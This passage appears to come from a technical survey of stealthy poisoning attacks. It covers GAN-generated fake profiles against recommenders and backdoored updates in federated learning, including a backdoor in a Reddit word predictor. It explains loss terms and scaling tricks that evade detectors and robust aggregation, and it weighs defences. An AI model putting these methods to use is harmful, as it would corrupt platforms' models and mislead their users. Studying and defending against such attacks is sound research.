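Lin and colleagues injected 50 fake users into MovieLens 100K, an attack size of about 5%. AUSH's advantage over the hand-designed average attack depended on the recommender. For randomly chosen targets, AUSH achieved an HR@10 of 0.201 on the neural recommender U-AutoEncoder, compared with 0.023 for the average attack. The figures were 0.185 and 0.179 on a version of matrix factorisation, and the average attack was slightly ahead on a second neural recommender, I-AutoEncoder.

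DCGAN's profiles had almost no effect in these tests and didn't look real. Their average distance from real users was 0.113, compared with 0.057 for the random attack and 0.012 for AUSH. This conflicts with the near-zero distance that Christakopoulou and Banerjee reported. The cause is unclear because the two groups trained their networks separately and wrote the distance formula slightly differently. A small distance is also weak evidence of stealth, since simple detectors easily catch the random attack despite its distance of only 0.057.

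Lin and colleagues also removed parts of AUSH's loss to see what each contributed. On I-AutoEncoder, averaged over ordinary and unpopular targets, the results were:

| Terms in the loss | HR@10 |
|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 0.088 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.144 |
| Reconstruction and shilling | 0.185 |
| All three | 0.168 |

Adding the discriminator to the other two terms therefore lowered the attack's hit ratio by about 9%, while the change in the target's predicted rating stayed at 1.50 stars. The discriminator may not have made the attack much harder to detect. The detector, FAP, spreads suspicion between accounts through the items they share. It also did badly against the version trained on reconstruction alone, although the results for that version varied more between targets. Since 90 of the 94 ratings are copied from the template, this copying is probably the main reason the fake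 profiles are hard to detect.

AUSH's discriminator is also very simple. In the published formula, it multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It would therefore miss the fake users in the earlier example who like both of two films or neither. They like each film as often as real users do, so no choice of weights does better than giving every profile a probability of 1/2.

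### Putting the promotion in the loss

The same research group's next attack, Leg-UP, puts the target's promotion directly into the generator's loss. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, assume that the attacker can see all the ratings but not the recommender. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate recommender on the real and fake profiles together, and adds this term to the GAN objective:

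$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\hat r_{uj})}$$

Here $\hat r_{uj}$ is the surrogate's predicted rating of item $j$ for real user $u$, and $t$ is the target. The fraction is the target's share of a user's total preference, with high ratings counting for much more than low ones. If the target's predicted rating is 1 and two competing items have ratings of 2 and 3, the target's share is 9% and the loss is 2.4. Raising the target's rating to 3 increases its share to 42% and reduces the loss to 0.9. The loss depends on how the target compares with other items, which determines whether it enters a top-ten list.

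Leg-UP still takes its filler items from real users, but the generator rewrites their ratings. It first gives each item a preference between 0 and 1, then converts that into stars using thresholds learned separately for each fake user. With fixed steps of 0.2, a preference of 0.85 would always become five stars, but with learned thresholds a stricter fake user might give only four. Training includes this conversion, whereas rounding the ratings afterwards could undo some of the optimisation.

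Lin and colleagues tested eight attacks on six recommenders and seven datasets, always with 50 fake users. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 in 30 of the 42 recommender-dataset combinations. The hand-designed segment attack had the highest in eight, Tang and colleagues' optimised attack in two, and the image GAN in none.

They then ran an unsupervised detector, meaning one that needs no labelled fakes, on different versions of the attack. On MovieLens 100K, the results were:

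| Version | Fakes flagged | HR@10 on SVD | HR@10 on NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-UP | 36% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Leg-UP without the discriminator | 46% | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Leg-UP with fixed rounding | 16% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| AUSH | 18% | 0.55 | 0.31 |

SVD is a form of matrix factorisation. The hit ratios were measured with no detector running, so they don't account for the flagged profiles.

The discriminator reduced the hit ratio on all six recommenders, by between 7% and 83%, but the detector caught about 18 of the 50 fakes instead of 23. That could be worthwhile for the attacker on SVD, where the hit ratio fell by only 8%, but less so on NeuMF, where it fell by two thirds. Lin and colleagues describe the discriminator as usually harmful to the attack but indispensable for stealth, and suggest treating it as optional.

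On Automotive, a set of Amazon product ratings, the discriminator increased the hit ratio on all six recommenders, possibly because ratings closer to real ones transfer better from the surrogate to other recommenders. But on one recommender the hit ratio rose from 0.0003 to 0.64, and a jump that large suggests that training results vary a lot. The tables don't include a range over repeated runs, so small differences between versions may be noise.

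Leg-UP's hit ratios are also far higher than the 0.015 that Huang and colleagues achieved on MovieLens 100K with about the same number of fake users. The main reason is probably that the recommenders were different. Huang and colleagues' NeuMF used only whether someone had rated a film, while Lin and colleagues changed NeuMF to predict star ratings. A recommender that ranks films by predicted stars can put an obscure film with fifty perfect ratings above popular films that average 4.3. The two results therefore don't show how much better one attack is than the other.

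### How undetectable Leg-UP was

On MovieLens 100K, the detector caught more than six times as many of Leg-UP's fake profiles as random flagging would, although Lin and colleagues call the profiles "virtually undetectable". Their precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 54 accounts, 18 of them fake. Flagging 54 accounts at random would catch fewer than three fakes. The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of honest users.

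On Automotive, the detector flagged about 55 accounts and caught fewer than one fake on average, which is what random flagging would achieve. The claim holds for this detector there, but the detector struggled against almost every attack on that dataset, including the hand-designed ones. The average Automotive profile in these tests had only four ratings, which gives any rating-based detector very little data, so the attacker's choice of platform may matter more than the choice of attack.

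The other evidence is a plot that Lin and colleagues made with t-SNE, a method that compresses long lists of numbers into points on a flat map. Leg-UP's fake profiles were scattered among the real users, while those of three other attacks bunched together. This variety should help against detectors that look for groups of similar accounts. But the plot can't establish that the fakes are indistinguishable from real users, because two groups that overlap on a flat map may be far apart in a dimension that the map leaves out.

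*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* adapts Leg-UP to platforms that also store users' personal attributes. The generator has more to imitate on these platforms because its fake ratings must fit those attributes.

### Plausible histories for generative recommenders

Some newer recommenders work like language models. They give every item a short code of several tokens, read a user's history as a sequence of these codes, and predict the next item's code one token at a time. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommenders of this type without training a generator or a discriminator.

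The attack aims to make the recommender suggest an obscure item, the target, right after a user has chosen a particular popular item, the trigger. Each fake history consists of one or two ordinary items, called the prefix, followed by the trigger and the target. In the paper's example, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal hose clamp. For a user who had just chosen the caliper, the clean model didn't include the clamp among its 50 candidates, while the poisoned model ranked it first.

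The attacker chooses prefixes by querying the recommender. A prefix scores well if the recommender often suggests its items and already tends to suggest the trigger after them. With $U$ for this score, the attack divides its fake histories among the prefixes according to the distribution $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]+\alpha H(\pi)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi(\text{prefix})\propto e^{U/\alpha}$$

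$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the histories are spread evenly. For two prefixes with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 divides the histories 60 to 40, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 divides them 88 to 12.

The objective has no term for detection. If the fake histories look natural, that is a side effect of choosing sequences to which the recommender assigns high probability. Spreading the histories out also makes them less alike.

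When fake histories made up 1% of the data, the share of triggered users who saw the target in their top ten rose by 52 percentage points on a set of industrial products, 34 on office products and 23 on short videos. The trigger accounts for most of the effect on the two product datasets, where random prefixes raised the share by 43 and 34 points with the trigger and by about zero without it. The carefully chosen prefixes made a clear difference on the videos, where random ones raised the share by only 10 points.

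Recommendations for other users stayed about as accurate as before, though accuracy dropped slightly for the videos. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

Zhang and colleagues then ran FAP, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of real users. It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the injected users, depending on the dataset, the attack size and how they built the network of users and items. Flagging accounts at random would catch 1%, so FAP was little or no better than chance.

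It is harder to say how much of this is due to AlignPoison, because the published FAP results cover no other attack. FAP might have missed the random prefixes just as completely. A second test, which does include a comparison, measured how far the recommender's internal representation of each history lay from those of clean histories, relative to the normal spread of the clean representations. AlignPoison's histories were much harder to separate from clean ones than those of a bandwagon attack, but that is an easy standard to beat, since bandwagon profiles all contain the same few popular items.

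Recommenders that read item descriptions or written instructions can also be attacked through text. Zhang and colleagues cite several such attacks, including *CheatAgent* (2024), which uses a language model as the attacker, and *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2025), which targets recommenders that represent items by their content. They couldn't compare against these attacks because the attacker in their setting can't change descriptions or prompts. If an attacker only rewrote a product description, a rating-based detector would find nothing, so the platform would have to check the text.

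### Detectors built with the attack in mind

The FAP detector dates from 2015. Zhang and colleagues list three attacks that were tested for stealth against it: AUSH in 2020, and PC-Attack and SUI-Attack in 2023. Evading FAP is weaker evidence of stealth with each later test, especially since FAP had almost no effect on the twelve newer attacks that Trust-GRS stopped.

Fake profiles that fool the attacker's discriminator may still be caught, because the platform can train a new classifier on the finished fakes, as Huang and colleagues did with SVM-TIA. Lin and colleagues published Leg-UP's code, so a defender can generate as many training examples as needed. None of the GAN attacks described here was tested against a detector trained on the fake profiles it generated.

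A defender who knows how an attack works can also look for its traces. AUSH copies 90 ratings from a real user who is still on the platform. If two honest users had rated the same 90 films and had a 40% chance of agreeing on each one, the chance that they would agree on all 90 is less than one in $10^{35}$, so a search for near-identical pairs of accounts should easily find AUSH's fakes. DegSim could miss them, because it averages similarity over 25 neighbours and only one of them is the template. The attacker could change some of the copied ratings, as Leg-UP does. But Leg-UP trims every template with more than 90 ratings to exactly 90, so an unusual number of its fake accounts would have the same number of ratings.

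AlignPoison's weak point is probably the trigger, as with IndirectAD. On the industrial products, a 1% attack is about 370 fake histories if each training interaction counts as one history. Split among 20 trigger-target pairs, that is about 18 histories per target in which the same popular item comes immediately before it. The targets come from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and would have had only a handful of genuine interactions. A platform could list the rare items that nearly always follow one particular product and have someone review them. Zhang and colleagues did not include a systematic study of defences, so nobody has yet measured how many legitimate pairs such a list would contain.

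## Malicious clients that add stealth to their training loss

A malicious client in federated learning controls its own training, so an attacker can add terms to the client's training loss that penalise updates the server's checks would flag. Researchers began doing this because sending a very large update, the most effective way to insert a backdoor, is also the easiest to detect.

### Enlarging an update until it survives averaging

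If a malicious client trains on backdoor examples and sends back its update, the honest clients' updates dilute the backdoor, and what remains soon fades from the model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) counter this by scaling up the malicious update before sending it, which researchers call boosting.

In their set-up, the server has a current model $G$ and $n$ clients in total. It adds up the updates of the clients chosen for the round, multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and adds the result to $G$. An attacker who has trained a model $X$ that contains the backdoor sends

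$$\tilde L=G+\gamma\,(X-G),\qquad \gamma=\frac{n}{\eta}$$

The server's multiplication cancels $\gamma$, so the next global model is $X$ plus the honest clients' contributions. Late in training, these contributions point in different directions and nearly cancel out, so the result is close to $X$. Early in training, they are large and mostly point the same way, so they soon overwrite the backdoor.

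Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two models. One was an image classifier trained by 100 clients, and the backdoor was meant to make it label cars with racing stripes as birds. The other was a word predictor trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, and the backdoor was meant to make it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single boosted update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. The success rate then fell gradually as honest clients continued training. A single unboosted update from poisoned data had no such effect.

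When malicious clients took part repeatedly, boosting by 1% of the image classifier's clients worked as well as data poisoning by 20%. On the word predictor, eight boosting clients in 80,000 (0.01%) reached a 50% success rate. Matching that with data poisoning would take at least 50 times as many clients, 0.5% according to the paper's introduction or 2.5% according to its results.

Both experiments used $\gamma=100$, so the malicious update was 100 times as long as the one the attacker's own training had produced.

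### An anomaly term in the loss

To hide the update, Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which detector the server uses, and add its measure of abnormality to the training loss:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term of the loss covers both ordinary and backdoor examples. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to evading the detector. The client still scales up the update after training. This method is called constrain-and-scale.

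Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly tested their attack against a detector that compares the direction of each submitted model $\tilde L$ with that of the previous global model $G$, using $L_{\text{anomaly}}=1-\cos(\tilde L,G)$. Suppose the global model is (10, 0). An honest client that adds (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.995 and an anomaly score of 0.005. If an attacker boosts the same change to (0, 10), the cosine falls to 0.71 and the score rises to 0.29. Training with the anomaly term gave a higher backdoor success rate than simply boosting less did at the same similarity. They show this in a plot for one trigger sentence, so it is hard to say how general the advantage is.

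If the server checks only the update's length, a simpler method works better. The client trains without any constraint, then boosts the update only up to the longest length $S$ that the server accepts:

$$\gamma=\frac{S}{\lVert X-G\rVert}$$

An update of length 0.5 could be boosted by a factor of 20 under a length limit of 10. Unconstrained training makes the attack less dependent on boosting because it puts most of the change into the parameters that matter most to the backdoor.

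An attacker can also spread the attack across several clients. When five of the 100 clients in a round were malicious and each kept its update's length within the normal range, the backdoor's success rate was 50%. A single malicious client with no length limit had reached almost 100%, so the limit roughly halved the success rate despite the extra clients.

### Two checks and an attack built to pass them

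In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) defined the server's checks and then designed an attack to pass them. Most of their experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the model to classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker.

The server's first check adds the update $\delta_m$ to the current model on its own and measures accuracy on a validation set. It compares this with a model that combines all the other updates, and accepts the client only if

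$$\text{acc}(G+\text{other updates, combined})-\text{acc}(G+\delta_m)<\tau$$

This test easily catches boosting. A client might boost its update tenfold because averaging will shrink it again, but the server tests the update at full size, before averaging.

The second check measures the distance from the client's update to each of the others. If these distances run from $R_m^{\min}$ to $R_m^{\max}$, and the distances among the other clients run from $R^{\min}$ to $R^{\max}$, the server requires

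$$\max\big\{|R_m^{\max}-R^{\min}|,\ |R_m^{\min}-R^{\max}|\big\}<\kappa$$

Suppose the honest updates are between 2 and 3 apart, and the server sets $\kappa=1.5$. A malicious update at distances of 8 to 9 from the honest ones scores 7 and fails. One at distances of 1.0 to 1.3 scores 2 and also fails, because it is too close to the honest updates. A client that imitates their average too well can fail this way. If honest updates differ from their common mean by independent errors of length $s$, two of them are typically about $1.4s$ apart, while their average is about $s$ from each.

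The attacker adds one term to the loss for each check:

$$\lambda L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\lVert\delta_m-\bar\delta\rVert$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the model classifies the sandal as a sneaker, and $\lambda$ boosts only this part of the objective. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary training error on the client's own data, and minimizing it keeps validation accuracy up. The last term keeps the update close to $\bar\delta$, the honest clients' combined update from the previous round. The client can calculate $\bar\delta$ by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model.

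With an accuracy threshold of 10%, the undisguised update never passed the first check. The update with the stealth terms passed in 10 of 15 rounds.

To avoid detection more often, Bhagoji and colleagues separated the two aims using alternating minimisation. The client takes a step towards making the model misclassify the sandal, boosts that step, and then takes several steps that reduce only the ordinary error and the distance from honest updates. It repeats this until both objectives are low enough. The attack then avoided detection in almost every round, and the distances between malicious and honest updates overlapped with the distances among honest updates.

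Stealth slowed the attack down. These are the global model's confidence levels that the sandal was a sneaker:

| Round | Undisguised | Undisguised, with forecast | Alternating | Alternating, with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In the forecast versions, the malicious client trains on the assumption that the honest clients will send the same combined update as last time. Without a forecast, stealth reduced the model's confidence in the attacker's intended output by nearly two thirds in round 3 but only about a tenth in round 4. With a forecast, stealth no longer reduced it by round 4. Stealth therefore only briefly delayed an attacker who could take part in every round.

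On a second dataset, used to predict people's incomes from census records, the undisguised attack lowered the model's accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Alternating minimisation kept accuracy at 84%, though the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen answer was only about 0.7. The clean-data term therefore helps hide the attack's effect on accuracy as well as the malicious update.

Bhagoji and colleagues gave all clients similar data, which should make a malicious update easier to spot but also makes the accuracy check look more practical than it is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds with data that differed between clients and a global model that was already 91% accurate. Of the 100 clients, 28 submitted a model at least once with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. A server with a strict accuracy threshold would have thrown out many honest updates.

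The two groups also disagree about whose attack would work in practice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Bhagoji and colleagues' backdoor fades so quickly that the attacker has to take part in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that replacing the whole model fails before training has converged. When they increased the number of clients to 100, with ten chosen per round, their own backdoor disappeared in some rounds without the attacker but was present at the end of training. Alternating minimisation also improved the malicious model's accuracy less in this test, because each client had only a tenth as much data for imitating honest training.

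### Clipping every update to a maximum length

A server doesn't have to decide who is malicious to limit the damage from boosting. It can shorten every update $\delta$ that exceeds a length $S$, which is called norm clipping:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)$$

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) studied clipping as a defense against boosting. Suppose ten clients have updates of length 2, and one boosts its update to 20 before sending it. Under plain averaging, the boosted update moves the model by 2. If the server clips updates to a maximum length of 3, the boosted update moves the model by only 0.3, and the honest updates are unaffected.

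Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with random noise, a combination designed to protect clients' privacy. The server sends every client the clipping bound, so the attacker can scale its update up to exactly that length. The backdoor still worked well for some trigger sentences when at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. With a bound of 15, five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than that. Bounds low enough to stop the attack completely also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, because they restricted honest clients' updates too.

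*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) combined two ways around clipping. In the first, called projection, the client applies the server's formula during training. Whenever its model moves further than $S$ from the global model, the client pulls it back to distance $S$ and continues training from there.

Projection can work better than shortening the finished update because the optimiser can adjust the update's direction to suit the length bound. Suppose unconstrained training changes one parameter by 4 and another by 3, giving an update of length 5, and the bound is 2.5. Shortening the update gives changes of 2 and 1.5. If the backdoor only works when the first parameter changes by at least 2.4, the shortened update fails, but changes of 2.4 and 0.7, which also have a length of 2.5, would succeed.

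The second way is to choose a backdoor that responds to rare inputs, called an edge-case backdoor. Few honest clients have such inputs in their data, so little in their training pushes back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already measured a similar effect by changing the last word of the trigger "pasta from Astoria is" and recording how long the boosted update had to be:

| Last word of the trigger | Occurrences in the data | Length of the update |
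|---|---|---|
| is | 8,600,000 | 53.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | 26.7 |

With a bound of 15, it would take four clients together to deliver the first update, but only two to deliver the last. However, a backdoor that depends on a rare phrase affects fewer people, unless the attacker can expose them to the phrase.

### Splitting a backdoor among clients

Malicious clients that all train on the same trigger send similar updates, which a server can look for. In a distributed backdoor, the attacker avoids this similarity by giving each malicious client a different piece of the trigger, such as one corner of a pixel pattern. The attacker later uses the whole trigger to activate the backdoor.

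In 2023, Lyu, Han and colleagues, in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, argued that cutting up a trigger by hand can distort the clients' training and push their models away from honest ones. Their own attack lets the malicious clients keep a common trigger but penalises similar models. Each malicious client $i$ also trains an honest version of its model, $h_i^{\text{honest}}$, as a reference. Together the clients minimise

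$$\sum_i\big(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{backdoor}}\big)+\alpha\sum_i\lVert h_i-h_i^{\text{honest}}\rVert+\beta\sum_{i,j}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

The $\alpha$ term keeps each malicious model close to its honest version, and the $\beta$ term makes the malicious models less alike. The clients also adjust the trigger, within a fixed distance of the original, so that the model can learn it more easily and with a smaller change.

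Lyu and colleagues tested the attack against 13 defences, with up to four malicious clients among the 20 in a round. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, some of the backdoor success rates were:

| Defence | Shared trigger, no disguise | Split trigger | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, which picks one update close to its neighbours | 89.0% | 0.1% | 90.8% |
| Median of each parameter | 60.3% | 2.5% | 92.3% |
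| FoolsGold, which distrusts clients that keep sending similar updates | 72.7% | 0.4% | 91.5% |

Cerberus did best, but the attack with no disguise also succeeded more than half the time against every defence on this dataset, so these results give little indication of how much the stealth terms helped. The effect was also harder to hide under Krum, where ordinary accuracy was 63% with Cerberus, compared with 69% with the split trigger, which had failed.

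The contrast is clearer on the loan data, where the undisguised attack had a success rate of zero in eight of the 14 defence settings, while Cerberus stayed above 99.9% in all of them. But this difference came from the adjusted trigger. When Lyu and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell to zero in the same eight settings. Removing either stealth penalty changed almost nothing, perhaps because each had a weight of only 0.0001. The distance penalty did matter on Fashion-MNIST, where the success rate under Krum was 62% without it and 95% when only the similarity penalty was removed.

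A trigger that the attacker adjusts to be easy to learn may also make a clean model give the attacker's chosen answer some of the time. Lyu and colleagues point out that a trigger that already produced this answer would need no poisoning. The published tables have no success rates for the adjusted trigger on a clean model, so some of the reported effect may not come from poisoning. The tables also have no results without a defence, so readers can't tell from them how much the stealth penalties weaken the attack.

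### Changing only the training data

An attacker can also poison only a client's data, so that the update comes from real training and has no artificial boost for the server to detect. The update would be accepted even if the server could verify that each client had trained correctly. But the attack is weaker without boosting. With one malicious client in ten, Bhagoji and colleagues couldn't get their sandal image misclassified, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of it in that client's data.

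Data-only attackers therefore tend to use many more clients. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, with 5% to 30% of clients malicious. Each malicious client trains a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. PCDM uses far fewer and coarser steps than usual and adds extra noise to guide the result. The images keep their correct labels and main features but are too vague to train the classifier well.

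Sun and colleagues chose a diffusion model because GANs, which an earlier attack called VagueGAN used, tend to produce images with too little variety. As a result, VagueGAN's malicious updates formed a small cluster among the more widely spread honest ones. A detector that only measured distance from the centre would miss them, but one that checked for unusual consistency could find them. PCDM's updates were spread out more like honest ones.

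The attack's formal goal is to lower accuracy as much as possible while keeping each update's distance from the others below the server's threshold. In practice, the attacker chooses values for the generator's amount of noise and number of steps that turn out to keep the distance small enough, rather than solving this constrained problem. More noise did more damage but moved the updates further from honest ones.

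When 30% of clients were malicious, all clients held similar data and there was no defence, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.7% to 37.3%. Simply relabelling images lowered it to 46.7%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, PCDM lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 97.1%. Sun and colleagues say that PCDM was consistently more effective than the older attacks, but one of those, VagueGAN, did more damage in four of the eight CIFAR-100 comparisons.

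Their claim that PCDM gets past robust aggregation is also too strong. With a larger model, the accuracies without an attack and with 30% of clients malicious were:

| Server's method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.3% → 84.7% | 66.0% → 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum, which averages several updates close to their neighbours | 83.5% → 82.8% | 52.7% → 50.7% |
| LASA, which filters each layer of the model separately | 92.0% → 85.8% | 64.0% → 61.2% |

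The attack lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. An operator might still avoid Multi-Krum, because it was less accurate without an attack than plain averaging was under attack. LASA gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 but prevented most of the damage on CIFAR-100.

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead aim to make a model confuse two particular classes, such as two kinds of steel defect. They train a GAN whose discriminator receives real images of the first class labelled as the second and learns to accept these pairs as genuine. The generator then produces new images that look like the first class but carry the second class's label.

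Since the server never sees these images, their realism matters only if it makes the client's update more like an honest one. To measure this, Liu and colleagues reduced each model to a point in two dimensions and compared the centres of the malicious and honest groups. On pictures of power-line parts, the centres were five to seven times closer than for three older attacks, including Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating minimisation. But groups with similar centres can still have very different spreads, which was the problem with VagueGAN.

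Across three industrial datasets, PoiCGAN succeeded on 84% of test images from the first class when eight of the 20 clients were malicious and did not boost their updates. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the improvement over older attacks, which was between 16 and 31 percentage points. Average accuracy on the whole task fell from 94% to 85%, which an operator might well notice. Boosting the updates raised the success rate but reduced accuracy more.

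Liu and colleagues then tested PoiCGAN against three defences, including Krum. Its average success rate fell to 67%, while the older attacks averaged 16% to 30%. Against FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and added noise, PoiCGAN succeeded 56.5% of the time.

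## Malicious updates kept within the spread of honest ones

PCDM and PoiCGAN rely on ordinary training to produce an update that passes the server's checks, but an attacker who forges updates can be more precise. Honest updates always differ somewhat from one another, and a server that accepts those differences also has to accept a malicious update that differs by no more. The attacker can therefore estimate the spread of honest updates and move as far in a harmful direction as that spread allows. Most attacks of this kind are untargeted, and researchers developed them to test robust aggregation rules.

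### What the robust rules compute

Suppose that $n$ clients send updates and at most $m$ of them are malicious. The best-known robust rules work as follows:

- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value.
- The trimmed mean drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Another version averages the $n-2m$ values nearest the median.
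- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest total and ignores all the others.
- Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.
- Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly until it has picked $n-2m$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4m$ picked values nearest the median.

Take five clients, one of them malicious, and a model with two parameters. Krum looks at each client's two nearest neighbours:

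| Client | Update | Two smallest squared distances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| C | (1, 3) | 4 + 5 | 9 |
| D | (4, 2) | 5 + 10 | 15 |
| E, malicious | (−8, −8) | 162 + 181 | 343 |

Krum selects A. But if E sends (1.5, 0.2), its squared distance to each of A and B is 0.89, for a total of 1.78. A and B now each have a total of 1.89, so Krum selects E.

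| Rule | Result if E sends (−8, −8) | Result if E sends (1.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0, −0.2) | (1.9, 1.44) |
| Median | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.5, 1.33) |
| Multi-Krum, averaging three | (1.33, 1.67) | (1.5, 0.73) |
| Krum | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.2) |

The honest updates average (2, 1.75). Plain averaging dilutes the hidden update, but Krum uses it unchanged as the aggregate, even though its second value is lower than any honest client's.

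Five clients are too few for Bulyan, which needs at least $4m+3$. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced Bulyan because a proof that training converges doesn't guarantee a useful model when there are many parameters. If honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is about 10. A malicious client could copy an honest update and change one parameter by 5, which is 500 times the usual difference, but its distance from the others would grow only to about 11.2. Krum could miss this change, while Bulyan's second step would discard the extreme value.

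### Finding a place among honest outliers

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) describe an attack that makes a small change to every parameter instead of a large change to one. They assume that honest clients' values for parameter $j$ are normally distributed with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Every malicious client sends $\mu_j+z\sigma_j$ for each parameter $j$.

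To work out how large $z$ can be, they ask when the malicious value would become the median. That takes a majority of clients at or beyond it, so some honest clients have to lie even farther out by chance. With $s$ for the number of honest clients needed and $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution below $z$, their formula is

$$s=\left\lfloor\tfrac{n}{2}+1\right\rfloor-m,\qquad z_{\max}=\max\left\{z:\ \Phi(z)<\frac{n-s}{n}\right\}$$

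For 50 clients, this gives:

| Malicious clients | Honest clients needed farther out | $(n-s)/n$ | Largest shift | Largest shift, counting only honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.75 | 1.43 |

The last column uses a correction from the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), where a reviewer writes the fraction as $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$. This makes more sense because only honest clients can supply the outliers. With 24 malicious clients and 26 honest ones, about 4% of the honest clients, or one client, would lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, but the attack needs two.

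The same updates can also mislead Krum. The expected squared distance is $2\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ between two honest updates and $(1+z^2)\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ between a malicious and an honest one, so the two are equal at $z=1$. With ten malicious clients among 51, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbors. The malicious clients all send the same update, so nine of the 39 distances for a malicious update are zero. In units of $\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, its total is 30 × 2 = 60, compared with 39 × 2 = 78 for an honest update, so Krum selects a malicious update.

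Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with $z=1$ and 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. They report the drops below as percentages, which must be relative, because a drop of 66 percentage points would make accuracy negative.

| Server's rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
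| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Accuracy under Krum was almost the same as the 20.9% reached when all clients shifted their parameters by one standard deviation, as would be expected if Krum nearly always selected a malicious update. Even when only 5% of clients were malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

A shift of one standard deviation is about twice what the formula allows for ten malicious clients among 51, so the malicious value was probably not the median. But the trimmed mean in these tests kept the 31 values nearest the median. If honest values follow a normal distribution, those 31 would typically include all ten malicious values, and the 20 discarded would all be honest. This would raise the malicious share of the averaged values from 20% to 32%, which helps explain why trimming did worse than plain averaging.

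The attacker doesn't necessarily need to see honest updates. If the malicious clients' data are representative of everyone's, they can train normally, compare their results and estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from them. However, another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that it wasn't stated whether the malicious clients in the experiments could see the honest clients' data.

Baruch and colleagues also used the permitted range to hide a backdoor. The malicious clients train on images with a bright square in one corner and add a training penalty for each parameter's distance from the mean, measured in units of $z\sigma_j$. They then move any parameter outside the range back to its edge. With a range of only 0.2 standard deviations and 24% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81% under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under plain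 averaging. The three defenses therefore made the model more vulnerable to the backdoor, although a wider range on MNIST gave a success rate of 100% under averaging too.

### Optimising against a known rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule can use that rule directly as the constraint. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, argue that an operator might publish the rule to earn users' trust. (Fang also led the work on the influence-based attack on recommenders.)

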